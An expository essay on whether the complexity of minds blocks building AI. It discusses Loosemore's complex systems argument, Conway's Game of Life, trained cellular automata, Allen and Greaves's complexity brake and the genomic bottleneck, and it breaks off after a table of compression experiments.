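# Whether the complexity of intelligence can be engineered around, and what makes a problem insurmountable

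## What is meant by the complexity of intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether intelligence is too complex to build. Some argue that minds are too complex for anyone to design, and a few argue that nobody can produce one by any method. Others reply that a builder need not understand the complexity, because evolution made minds without a designer and computers can learn things their programmers never worked out. At its simplest, the dispute is about whether someone who does not know how minds work can still build one.

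In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, recounted a conversation with a man without technical training who praised neural networks, programs that loosely resemble the brain, because they solve problems and nobody knows how. The man thought intelligence was much too difficult to understand, so people would have to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky answered that a person's ignorance of how a machine works cannot be what makes it work, and that such a builder would have no grounds for expecting a good result. Still, he rejected none of five popular schemes for getting round the problem as strictly impossible. He thought that copying a scanned brain piece by piece and evolving a mind from scratch would both succeed eventually, given enough time and computing power. The other three schemes were to run neural networks on a computer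 as powerful as a brain, to wait for the internet to grow complex enough to think, and to type in a vast stock of common-sense facts.

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis (1988) called it "seductive" to suppose that thought would start by itself once somebody had wired together enough simple parts. He objected that this idea gives no guidance on which parts to connect to which.

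People on every side of this argument appeal to "complexity", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd remark that it would take many different concepts to capture everything the word covers. Arguments about minds rely mostly on four of them.

### Four meanings of the word

In everyday speech, something is complex if it has many intricate parts, and the stock example is a jumbo jet. The essay *Rules and Complex Systems* calls a jumbo jet merely "complicated" because the relations between its many components are fixed and clear, so engineers can take it apart, reassemble it and predict from the parts how it will fly. Hillis came to see minds as complex in at least the everyday sense. In an interview that Web of Stories recorded in 2016, he described intelligence as a collection of many intelligences (visual, emotional, symbolic and so on)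 that work together, with conscious reasoning only a small part of the whole. He got this view from his teacher Marvin Minsky. If it is right, building an intelligence means building many different things, which would take a lot of work but is not in itself a reason to expect failure.

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gell-Mann illustrated this with pi in an interview for Web of Stories. Someone who sees the second million binary digits of pi may well take them for a random string, until a hint reveals that a very short description generates them all. A million coin tosses look just as patternless, but almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

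In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky shows how this definition differs from the ordinary meaning of complexity. He suggests that a program that unfolded the entire universe from the laws of physics might need only about 500 bits, while a program that printed the Earth alone would need far more, because it would also have to specify the Earth's location. Another program might run a contest among 10<sup>44</sup> simulated organisms, with no outside source of randomness, and print the winner. However intricate the winner is, its shortest description is no longer than that program. Random noise has the greatest description length of all and does nothing useful. Gell-Mann and Lloyd think the ordinary meaning of complexity is closest to what they call effective complexity, the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, leaving out its random features. By that measure,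 both the digits of pi and the coin tosses are simple.

Description length measures how much information a builder has to get from somewhere. Hillis estimated it for what a person learns in a lifetime. Experiments on memorising syllables suggested a rate well below 100 bits a second. At that rate, for sixteen hours a day, a twenty-year-old who never forgot anything would hold less than 50 billion bits, and Hillis thought the true lifetime average was far lower. He settled on 10<sup>9</sup> bits (125 megabytes), give or take a factor of a hundred. He found this encouraging as a would-be builder, though it distressed him as a human being. The estimate leaves out what people inherit, which Hillis says supplies the framework for interpreting what they learn, so it cannot be the description length of a whole mind.

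Complexity can also mean computational complexity, which is how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, written *n*. If the steps grow as *n*², doubling the size of the problem quadruples the work, but if they grow as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, adding a single item is enough to double the work.

| *n* | *n*² steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps | Time for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps at a billion a second |
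|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | about 40 trillion years |

Faster machines help little with the second kind of growth. A computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about ten items larger in the same time.

Some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a large jigsaw with no helpful picture on its pieces: assembling it may take an unfeasibly long search, but a glance shows whether the finished puzzle is right. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. ("Quick" and "fast" here mean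 that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.) The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every case of it, and whether one could exist is the P versus NP question. According to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026), most researchers expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. At the end of November 2026, *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours but no solution.

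NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, which may be nothing like the inputs that occur in practice. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people routinely solve travelling salesman problems. They have found the best route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible length. A post on the Computational Complexity blog, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), calls the current state of computing "Optiland", where we have most of the benefits a fast general method would bring and codes are still unbroken. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* observe that the worst case is often a more reliable guide to difficulty than the average, unless one can say something fairly specific about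 which inputs will occur.

The remaining meaning comes from the study of complex systems. A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can in practice derive its overall behaviour from the rules the parts follow. The philosopher Paul Cilliers used to say that a jumbo jet is complicated but a mayonnaise is complex. *Modesty is a Virtue*, in Theory, Culture & Society, explains that a jet can be described exactly, while a complex system always eludes exact description. Hillis's example was water, in which the same fairly simple forces between molecules produce snowflakes, whirlpools and a sudden boiling point. The connection between the forces and the shapes is far from obvious. A computer may be able to run such rules forward and show what happens, but a designer still wouldn't know which rules to choose to get a particular result. Richard Loosemore relies on this difficulty when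 he argues that nobody can design a mind by working back from the behaviour they want.

These properties can occur separately. The jet has many parts and a long description, but its behaviour follows from its design. The coin tosses have a longer description than the digits of pi, but no workings. A program that tries every possible tour for the travelling salesman takes only a few lines to write, but with a hundred cities it would take far too long to finish. The physicist Charles Bennett defined a measure of this gap called "logical depth", which Wolfram Science gives as the number of steps needed to reproduce a thing from its shortest description. A mind might have a fairly short description and an enormous logical depth, in which case the difficulty would lie in the amount of computation rather than the length of the description.

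An argument that shifts from one meaning of complexity to another therefore needs an extra premise, which it often lacks. Yudkowsky examines an argument that an AI cut off from the world cannot make itself more intelligent, because a sealed system cannot increase its own description length. The premise is true by definition if the system has no source of randomness, but the conclusion follows only if greater ability requires a longer description, which it doesn't. Adding random bits to a system lengthens its description without teaching it any mathematics.

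### Building, understanding and predicting

"Mastering" the complexity of a mind is also ambiguous, since it can mean building, understanding or predicting one. Building a mind means having a procedure that produces a working one. Understanding it means being able to explain how its parts produce its behavior, ideally well enough to repair it. Predicting it means being able to say what it will do in a given case before it does it.

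Hillis wrote a simulation in which hundreds of thousands of small programs, each a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, competed at sorting numbers. The more accurate and efficient programs were more likely to survive, and the survivors bred, with occasional random mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, the population sorted very efficiently. Hillis admitted that he did not understand in detail how the programs had come about or how they worked, and that he would have had very little idea how to fix the simulation if it had failed. He had built something he did not understand in detail. Whether someone can predict what such a program will do depends on what they want to predict. Anyone can predict that a correct sorting program will output the same numbers in order, even with no idea what steps it will take.

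We can also understand something without being able to predict or make it. Physicists have a good account of why stars shine but cannot make a star. In Hillis's example, biologists can use natural selection to explain why flying animals have light bones, but not why some animals took to flight and others did not. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats prediction as necessary, though not sufficient, for deep scientific understanding. The biologists' case suggests that "necessary" is a bit strong, unless it means predicting some things rather than the whole course of events.

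These distinctions now matter in practice because of artificial neural networks, which the man in Yudkowsky's story admired and which now underlie most leading AI systems. A network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Programmers choose how the units are arranged, but a training procedure sets the parameters. It starts them at random values. It then runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps a very large number of times. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes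 the result as "grown" rather than built.

A trained network is complex in several of the senses above. It has a vast number of parts, each following a trivial rule, and nobody can tell from the rule how the whole network will behave. Its description length is harder to judge than the parameter count suggests. The training program, the examples and the random starting values are together enough to reproduce every parameter, so the shortest description cannot be appreciably longer than those three combined.

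Researchers disagree about whether anyone understands such a network. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) objects to calling these systems mysterious, because people designed and built them and so know their mechanical structure, their purpose and the mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues instead that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task. Both claims can be true, since the first concerns the arrangement of units and the purpose of training, and the second concerns what billions of trained parameters have come to compute. A builder who wants to repair a network or predict when it will fail needs the second kind of knowledge, which is scarce. In August 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still described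 interpreting networks of that size as an unsolved problem.

### Two questions

One question is whether people can build something without understanding it. A commenter in the 2012 rerun of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* thought the answer was obvious, writing that "You can build things you don't understand" and that people routinely do so with machine learning. This is uncontroversial for sorting programs but less simple for minds, because understanding comes in degrees. Hillis described a fluid simulation in which identical particles move at one speed on a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. It produces whirlpools and even realistic turbulence, and its makers did not have to work out the forces between real molecules. But they were physicists who knew a lot about fluids, and they used that knowledge to choose which features of real water to keep. The open question is how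 much knowledge of that kind the builder of a mind would need, and how much evolution or training could supply instead.

The other question is what would show that a difficulty is permanent. In the parable *Artificial Addition* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines people who add by instinct without knowing how. Their engineers build calculators from giant tables of stored sums, their experts expect a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old to take at least a century, and one party concludes that the problem is too hard for humans. They have all mistaken their own ignorance for a property of arithmetic. The parable is convincing about how ignorance feels from the inside, but it proves less about minds, because readers already know that addition has a compact solution, and nobody knows whether intelligence has one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay made a related point, that not every problem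 has to be amenable to insight.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since argued in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that intelligence is intelligible in principle, partly because claims that something is beyond explanation have a very poor record in science. That record makes a hard barrier less likely, meaning a difficulty that no permitted method can overcome with the resources that could be available, but it doesn't rule one out. Hard barriers do exist. For example, mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Someone who says that intelligence is too complex to build needs evidence that distinguishes a hard barrier from a temporary obstacle, which can be overcome with more knowledge, more resources or a different method. Decades of failed attempts are not enough, because we would expect them in either case.

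## The argument that a complex system cannot be designed from its parts

Richard Loosemore, who worked on both AI and cognitive psychology, believed that if minds are complex systems, the usual way of designing an AI cannot succeed. He called this the complex systems problem. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, gave an early version of it on a mailing list. He developed it in a paper for a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle the whole range of problems people handle) and in posts over the next two years. The reasoning runs as follows:

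1. Complex systems show regularities in their overall behaviour that nobody can derive from the rules their parts follow.
2. Minds probably contain at least some complexity of this kind.
3. Nobody can therefore work back from the intelligent behaviour they want to the local mechanisms that would produce it.

Loosemore was attacking a method in which designers decide what an intelligent system should do, pick mechanisms that look suited to doing it, and assume that the whole will behave like the parts. A day after his first post, he wrote that he believed other approaches to AGI would work. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, think AGI is impossible, and hold in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no computer can ever contain a mathematical model of a system like the brain.

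He took the claim about complex systems from people who study them by building systems out of many simple units that interact and adapt. Most of these systems turn chaotic or freeze. A few settle into orderly behaviour, and systems with very different rules show much the same large-scale patterns.

Loosemore admitted that he could not prove that minds are like this, and argued from a similarity in mechanisms. In nearly every proposal for an AGI, he said, the units depend on one another in tangled ways, especially once the designer explains how the system will learn, and in other systems such units usually produce complexity. In 2008 he listed four warning signs: the units have memory, they change over time, they respond to each other as individuals rather than as members of a type, and their effects are not proportional to their causes. He challenged readers to name a system with all four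 that anyone understands. A critic on the mailing list replied that plenty of AI programs had all four and worked roughly as planned, citing Google's computer systems as a large example. By the critic's account, Loosemore then narrowed the claim to powerful AGI without saying at what scale the trouble would begin. His suspicion about minds is still reasonable, but it is hard to test on smaller systems.

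### Working backwards in the Game of Life

Loosemore's favourite illustration was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and which became famous in 1970. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either occupied or empty, and each with eight neighbours. Gardner, in *The Game of Life, Part I*, gives the rules for each step, or "tick":

- An occupied cell with two or three occupied neighbours stays occupied.
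- Any other occupied cell becomes empty.
- An empty cell with exactly three occupied neighbours becomes occupied.

All the cells change at the same moment. Here is what happens to a five-cell pattern called a glider, with occupied cells in black:

| Start | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
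| □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

At the start, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the row of three each have only one occupied neighbour, so both become empty. The other three occupied cells have two or three neighbours and survive. Two empty cells have exactly three occupied neighbours, one at the left end of the second row and one below the middle of the row of three, so both fill. After two ticks the shape is a shifted mirror image of the original. After four it has its original shape again, one cell further down and one further right, and it repeats this cycle until it meets something.

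Working through the four ticks by hand proves from the rules that the glider moves. But somebody has to think of trying those five cells, and there is nothing about movement in the rules. Even Conway often could not tell what his game would do. He followed another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 ticks without finding out how it ended. Other people found that it settles down at tick 1,103. He also conjectured that no finite pattern could grow for ever, and offered a prize of $50 for a proof or disproof. In November 1970 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it by disproving the conjecture with a pattern that fires off a new glider every 30 ticks.

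Loosemore claimed that no function exists that would take the rules of Life and return all the regular forms, "not just some". This is close to a theorem, because Life can carry out any computation. A method that could predict the fate of every pattern could therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, and no method can do that. But a builder may need only some facts about the overall behaviour, and people have derived some from the rules. Conway proved that nothing can travel diagonally faster than one cell every four ticks, which is the glider's speed. The mathematician Alvy Ray Smith proved that there are patterns no earlier pattern could produce, though he could not give an example.

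Loosemore cared more about the reverse question of whether Conway could have started with the patterns he wanted and worked out rules that would generate them. Some subscribers to the mailing list argued that running simulations and looking for patterns is as good as explaining them. Loosemore replied that this kind of explanation would not have helped Conway find his rules. Newton could find the law of gravity because compact mathematics connects it to the elliptical orbits of the planets. If the only way to derive the orbits from the law had been to simulate millions of kinds of particle, he would never have guessed the law.

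Conway's design of the Game of Life fits this argument fairly well. According to Gardner, he chose his rules after long experiment. He wanted broad properties, such as simple patterns that change for a considerable time before they settle down. He got the kind of world he wanted by trial and error, and the glider was discovered in it.

John von Neumann, however, had already designed a grid world from the behaviour he wanted. In the 1950s he set out to prove that a machine could copy itself. As Conway tells it in Plus Magazine, whenever von Neumann wanted an ability, such as sending messages, he added a few more possible states for each cell, until he had 29. Conway thought the result "a real mess", but it let von Neumann prove that a configuration of about 200,000 cells would reproduce itself. Designers can evidently work back from a goal if they are free to make the parts elaborate and keep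 the interactions simple enough to follow. Loosemore could fairly answer that such a system is complicated rather than complex. The question would then be whether a mind could be built in von Neumann's style, and we cannot learn that from grid worlds.

Life also shows how experiment and design can alternate. Nobody derived the gun from the rules, but once the MIT group had found it, they and others could use it as a component in their designs. The group placed eight guns so that their streams of Conway's gliders collide and assemble a larger moving object about every 300 ticks. Stephen Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century* describes engineering inside Life as a mixture of human effort and fairly automated search.

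### The concept-builders

The Game of Life has no purpose, so Loosemore invented an example closer to a mind. He supposed that evolution, while improving simple nervous systems, produced units he called "concept-builders". Each unit constantly competes with the others, and most are inactive at any moment. Some produce new units, and some come to focus intensely on what a small cluster of other units is doing.

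In Loosemore's story, such a mind works because its units fight, much as species in an ecology stay in balance without cooperating at all. People who looked into it by introspection would nonetheless see mostly order. One unit would seem to stand for "chair" and another for "upside-down", and when two units had offspring, two concepts would seem to have combined into a new one. An engineer would naturally want to build a tidier version, in which every unit has a definite meaning and none of them fight, but removing some of the fighting would make the intelligence collapse.

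He did not think the disorder had to be extensive. Perhaps 99 per cent of the system would be understandable, and 1 per cent would appear to serve no purpose. An engineer could not find the missing 1 per cent by asking what job it does, because what the mechanisms look like has no relationship to what they do for the whole. If this is how minds are, Loosemore said, a builder has three options:

- Build the tidy version and hope. This will never work.
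- Build the tidy version and then look for whatever is missing. This could conceivably work, but the builder would have to go through a catalogue of all possible mechanisms, and even a billionth of the effort evolution spent would take for ever.
- Stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system, because evolution has already done the searching, and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

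Loosemore recommended the last of these. He said he was describing a risk, and argued that nobody can know beforehand how likely it is. Since ignoring a real problem would be ruinous, he thought researchers should assume the worst. He added that the complex systems problem would lead us to expect the fifty years of disappointment in AI. It would, but so would a lack of computing power or good ideas, so the disappointment is weak evidence for the problem.

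His example also raises a problem for his own recommendation. If the crucial 1 per cent looks like pointless noise, a psychologist who describes human cognition from the outside may leave it out for the same reason the engineer does. Loosemore's answer, in his 2006 paper, was a research programme called "theoretical psychology", in which researchers would systematically test how different local mechanisms affect the performance of the whole system. He said the few similar attempts had quickly produced impressive results. In 2013 he went further and called for software that would generate large sets of models within a framework that generalises connectionism, the tradition of modelling minds as networks of simple units. Researchers would no longer need to derive the right mechanism if they started near the human one and could test enough variants.

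### Can a system tune itself?

Ben Goertzel, who was designing an AGI system called Novamente, agreed with much of this. In an email exchange with Loosemore and James Ratcliff, he accepted that an AGI would contain a lot of complexity and that people probably could not set all its parameters from outside, but he thought the system could tune itself.

One difficulty is that if a component is complex, the component that tunes it must be complex too, and then something has to tune the tuner. Goertzel suggested that a tuner can be slightly less complex than the component it tunes. If so, each tuner in the chain is a little simpler than the last, and the chain can end in something simple enough for a person to set by hand. He conceded that he had not defined complexity and that many systems cannot be tuned this way, but claimed that someone could build an AGI from components that can.

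Loosemore replied with a hypothetical case in which tuning seems unable to help. He supposed that an AGI attaches a number to each statement to record how true it is, so that "I like cats" might get 0.9, and that this method fails as the system grows. He also supposed that the only designs that work store no such numbers, and calculate a truth value from many connected symbols when one is needed. No adjustment of the numbers would turn the first design into the second, so the AGI would have to stop and rebuild itself. Ratcliff, who sided with Goertzel, remarked that nobody had yet shown whether symbol systems or neural networks could scale up to an AGI.

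Loosemore was right about his example, but the line between tuning a system and redesigning it is less firm than his argument requires. In a neural network, setting a weight to zero removes a connection, so training can change which parts affect which. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which training chose one of sixteen logical operations for each of 3,199 logic gates in a fixed network. The system trained on what happens to the central cell in all 512 possible arrangements of a three-by-three block in Conway's Game of Life, and it learned the rules perfectly. The finished circuit used only 336 gates, not counting those that merely passed a signal along. Tuning had turned a generic structure into a specific mechanism. However, people still chose the number of layers and the wiring, so the worry about bad architecture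 remains.

Training a large network needs only one link of Goertzel's chain of ever simpler tuners, because the procedure that adjusts the network is far simpler than the network it produces.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In his 2005 posts, Loosemore argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about Bayesian reasoning, which uses probability theory to work out how far to revise a belief given new evidence. Loosemore thought that its admirers had confused a description with a mechanism. An intelligent system might, on the whole, behave roughly in line with the theory, but that is no reason to think its parts do Bayesian calculations. He compared them to the followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who described the motions of the planets with circles upon circles, called epicycles. They could match any observation by adding enough circles, but they were still wrong about what makes planets move.

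Yudkowsky challenged him to name three subtleties of real intelligence that the theory could not handle, and offered to describe how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle each one. Yudkowsky said he used the theory to measure how powerful an intelligence is, as an aircraft designer needs to measure lift. Knowing how to measure lift is not enough to build an aeroplane, but people who can't measure it are unlikely to build one. He also reversed the astronomy analogy. If planets really move in ellipses, and ellipses take too much computation, an astronomer may have to approximate them with epicycles. The astronomer should still know that the real paths are ellipses, because this helps in finding good approximations.

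Loosemore called the challenge pointless, since a follower of Ptolemy with infinitely many epicycles could have issued it too. He argued that a real Bayesian system, which had to learn its own concepts from the world, would need adaptive parts, and that adaptive parts bring complexity. He did not claim that a Bayesian system with unlimited computing power would fail at any particular task. If a real system reasoned the same way as a whole as it did in its parts, he argued, it would be an anomaly among complex systems, and he demanded that somebody build such a system.

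The two men were largely defending different claims. Yudkowsky's reply about ellipses shows that a theory of ideal reasoning can be useful to people whose machines only approximate it, but not that they can find such a machine by starting from the theory, which Loosemore denied. Yudkowsky asked what the study of complex systems could predict about minds, at least better than chance. Loosemore never told him, and took the request as a sign that Yudkowsky had missed the point. But a warning that a design will fail is itself a prediction, and an engineer can't do much with it without some account of which designs fail and when.

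### What people have built since

Researchers can now start with a pattern and find local rules that grow it, which is a version of what Loosemore thought Conway could not have done. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* describes how Alexander Mordvintsev, a scientist at Google, set out to do this in 2020. He used a small neural network to control how each cell responds to its neighbours, and trained it to reduce the difference between the pattern the cells grew and the picture he wanted. He has grown patterns of lizards and butterflies this way. One damaged butterfly grew a new wing, although he had not trained the network to do this.

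Miotti and colleagues did the same with cells that are strictly on or off, as they are in Life. They trained the system to turn random noise into a checkerboard of 16 by 16 cells, and scored only the picture after twenty steps, leaving the steps in between unspecified. Training produced a working rule, which had five gates once they removed those that did nothing. The rule also produced a correct checkerboard on a grid four times larger than the training grid. The rule for a lizard used 577 gates. These are simple targets, and Miotti and colleagues report that larger ones remain difficult because training is numerically unstable and needs a lot of manual adjustment.

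Searches of this kind do not always find a perfect rule. In one standard test, the cells of a one-dimensional grid must all end up in whichever state was in the majority at the start, though each can see only a few others. Early evolved rules did worse than rules people had written by hand. *Gene Expression Programming* reports evolved rules that beat every human-written one, at about 82.5 per cent accuracy. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes automating the recognition of success as well, by using large AI models to look through possible worlds for ones that show a desired phenomenon.

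This is consistent with what Loosemore said about derivation, since nobody deduced the lizard's rule from the lizard. But he moved too quickly from the claim that nobody can deduce the mechanism to the claim that finding it would take for ever. Searching his catalogue of all possible mechanisms is hopeless because he assumed that it is in no useful order, so a searcher can't use a near miss to decide where to look next. Mordvintsev's procedure works because it can use near misses this way. He made the state of each cell vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so the training procedure can calculate, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would make the picture better or worse.

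Mordvintsev also found something like the unexplained 1 per cent. He had to give each cell hidden variables, which do not appear in the picture but help guide its growth. "If you don't do that, it just doesn't work," he told Quanta Magazine. He discovered this without a search on the scale of evolution, and training determined how the cells used the variables.

A checkerboard is far simpler than a mind, but the large networks behind today's leading AI systems came from the same kind of training. They support Loosemore on several points. The rules their units follow look nothing like reasoning, and nobody can tell from those rules what a given network will be able to do, although developers can predict its average error quite well from its size and the amount of training data. Nobody derived the billions of parameters by analysing the desired behaviour. Developers chose the architectures and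 training methods largely by trying many and measuring the results, as Loosemore had urged the field to do.

Loosemore was wrong that the experiments had to start by imitating the mechanisms of the human mind. Developers did not copy those mechanisms, beyond a loose resemblance between the networks' units and nerve cells. They trained the networks to imitate the mind's output, using enormous quantities of human writing. A defender could say with some justification that this brought in the human cognitive system by another route, but it is not the route Loosemore advised. He also forecast that if the field ignored him, it would go round in circles and never make much progress in general learning, but a single network trained mainly on text can now translate, write programs and do mathematics.

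In 2005, Loosemore drew another conclusion, about what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning AI that can be relied on to act for people's good. Loosemore wrote that if the AGI systems that work turn out to be complex, nobody can absolutely guarantee that they will be friendly, though there might be other indications. Yudkowsky had already conceded that people sometimes build technology without knowing what they are doing. He had given up that approach himself because he wanted a friendly AI and not just any AI, and had resolved to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it.

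## Whether a mind must be understood before one can be built

In "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that nobody could write the software for a human-level AI without a deep understanding of the mind. This is a more basic reason than safety for understanding minds first. They were mainly responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that by 2045 machines would improve so fast that they surpassed all human abilities, an event he and others called the singularity.

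AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the argument in steps like these:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from a design made from scratch that does the same job.
3. The scientific understanding will not arrive by 2045, because each level of the brain that researchers come to understand leads to a more complicated one.
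4. A copy will not arrive by then either, because even a good scan leaves out how the parts behave.
5. Nor will a design from scratch, because AI research is far from the goal and does not seem to be speeding up.

Allen and Greaves called the difficulty in the third step the complexity brake, and thought it slowed AI research as well as neuroscience. In passages quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need increasingly specialised knowledge and increasingly complex theories. They accepted that the singularity might happen one day, so they were describing a persistent but temporary obstacle.

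The argument depends on rates of progress, but AI Impacts found too little support in the article to evaluate them. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes an estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Assuming progress in line with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, he estimated that it would take about ten million years to work through the interactions among two million neurons in the visual cortex. A figure that large makes sense only if every possible combination of neurons might matter, not just pairs. Two million neurons form about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> pairs, and researchers who began at one pair a year and doubled their speed every two years would finish those in about eighty years. Koch did not think the task was hopeless, because the parts of a brain may form modules, as the components of an electronic circuit do,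 which would leave far fewer combinations to check.

*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argues that people do not need to understand a mind to build one, because scanning lets them simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already disputed this in the fourth step of their argument, and only experiments with scanned brains can show who was right.

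### What the genome can hold

For years, Kurzweil had instead argued to people who thought the brain too complex that it must be simpler than it looks, because the instructions for growing one fit into the genome. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the human genome at 800 million bytes and estimated that 23 million remain after removing the repetitions, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. He later raised that estimate to about 50 million. Since a list of the brain's connections would take about a million times more information than the genome, he concluded that the genes specify processes that begin with a lot of randomness and then organise themselves.

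The arithmetic is easy to check. DNA has four bases, so each base pair carries two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has some 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them, according to Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, rounds the neurons up to 10<sup>11</sup> and works out what a full wiring list would need:

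- Picking out one target among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits.
- Doing this for 10<sup>14</sup> synapses takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold if it contained only wiring instructions, even without counting the strength of each connection. Small animals do not have this problem. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome has room for about 200 million.

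Human genes must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of its connections. These rules can be very short. One of Zador's examples is to connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which would wire a grid of any size. Another, to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, takes one line to state but an enormous amount of computation to carry out.

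The biologist PZ Myers (2010) rejected the whole inference in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the process. He compared the inference to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that this is all the information needed to make Microsoft Word. He added that each of the brain's pyramidal neurons is unique and that the genome does not specify the differences.

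The processor is a good analogy for part of the problem, because Word's code comes from outside the processor and a brain also takes in information from outside, through experience. Hillis's estimate of what a person learns in a lifetime, about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, is smaller than the genome, although experience may shape the wiring in ways that no memory test measures. But much of what makes each neuron unique is probably chance. A builder who wants a working mind, and not a copy of a particular person's, does not need to reproduce it, since other people's brains developed with different chance results and work just as well. The remaining interactions inside the brain, like those in Yudkowsky's contest of simulated organisms, cannot make the shortest description longer.

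A more serious difficulty is that a genome specifies nothing without a cell to read it. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain why the genome is not a blueprint. The parts of a blueprint match the parts of the finished object, and it shows what the object should look like but not how to build it. A blueprint also leaves little room for variation, yet genetically identical animals raised in effectively identical conditions still turn out differently. A recipe is a better comparison, because it relies on the chemistry of baking without describing it.

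Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution and development to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images of, say, horses through a narrow middle layer and learns to produce new horse images from the result. On this view, evolution compressed the information into the genome, and the growing embryo unpacks it. But the embryo has to build the machinery for unpacking as it grows, starting from a fertilised egg that contains more than DNA. The 775 megabytes are therefore a description for a system that already has living cells and chemistry. An engineer with a computer would have to simulate these or find a substitute.

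Kurzweil's argument makes it likely that the design information for a brain is modest, but this does not mean that anyone will soon work out the design. Myers rightly complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much neuroscientists already knew or how much they still needed to know.

### Networks with a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck, and suspects that it is useful. A small genome has no room for special cases, so it has to keep the wiring rules that work in many situations. One species of lungfish has a genome more than forty times the size of ours, which suggests that evolution could have given us a larger one.

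Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller one to represent the genome. The small network took the labels of any two units in the large one and returned the strength of the connection between them. In each round, they trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to approximate the resulting connections, and used its output as the large network's starting point for the next round. After many rounds, they tested how well a newly generated large network performed before any training of its own.

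| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

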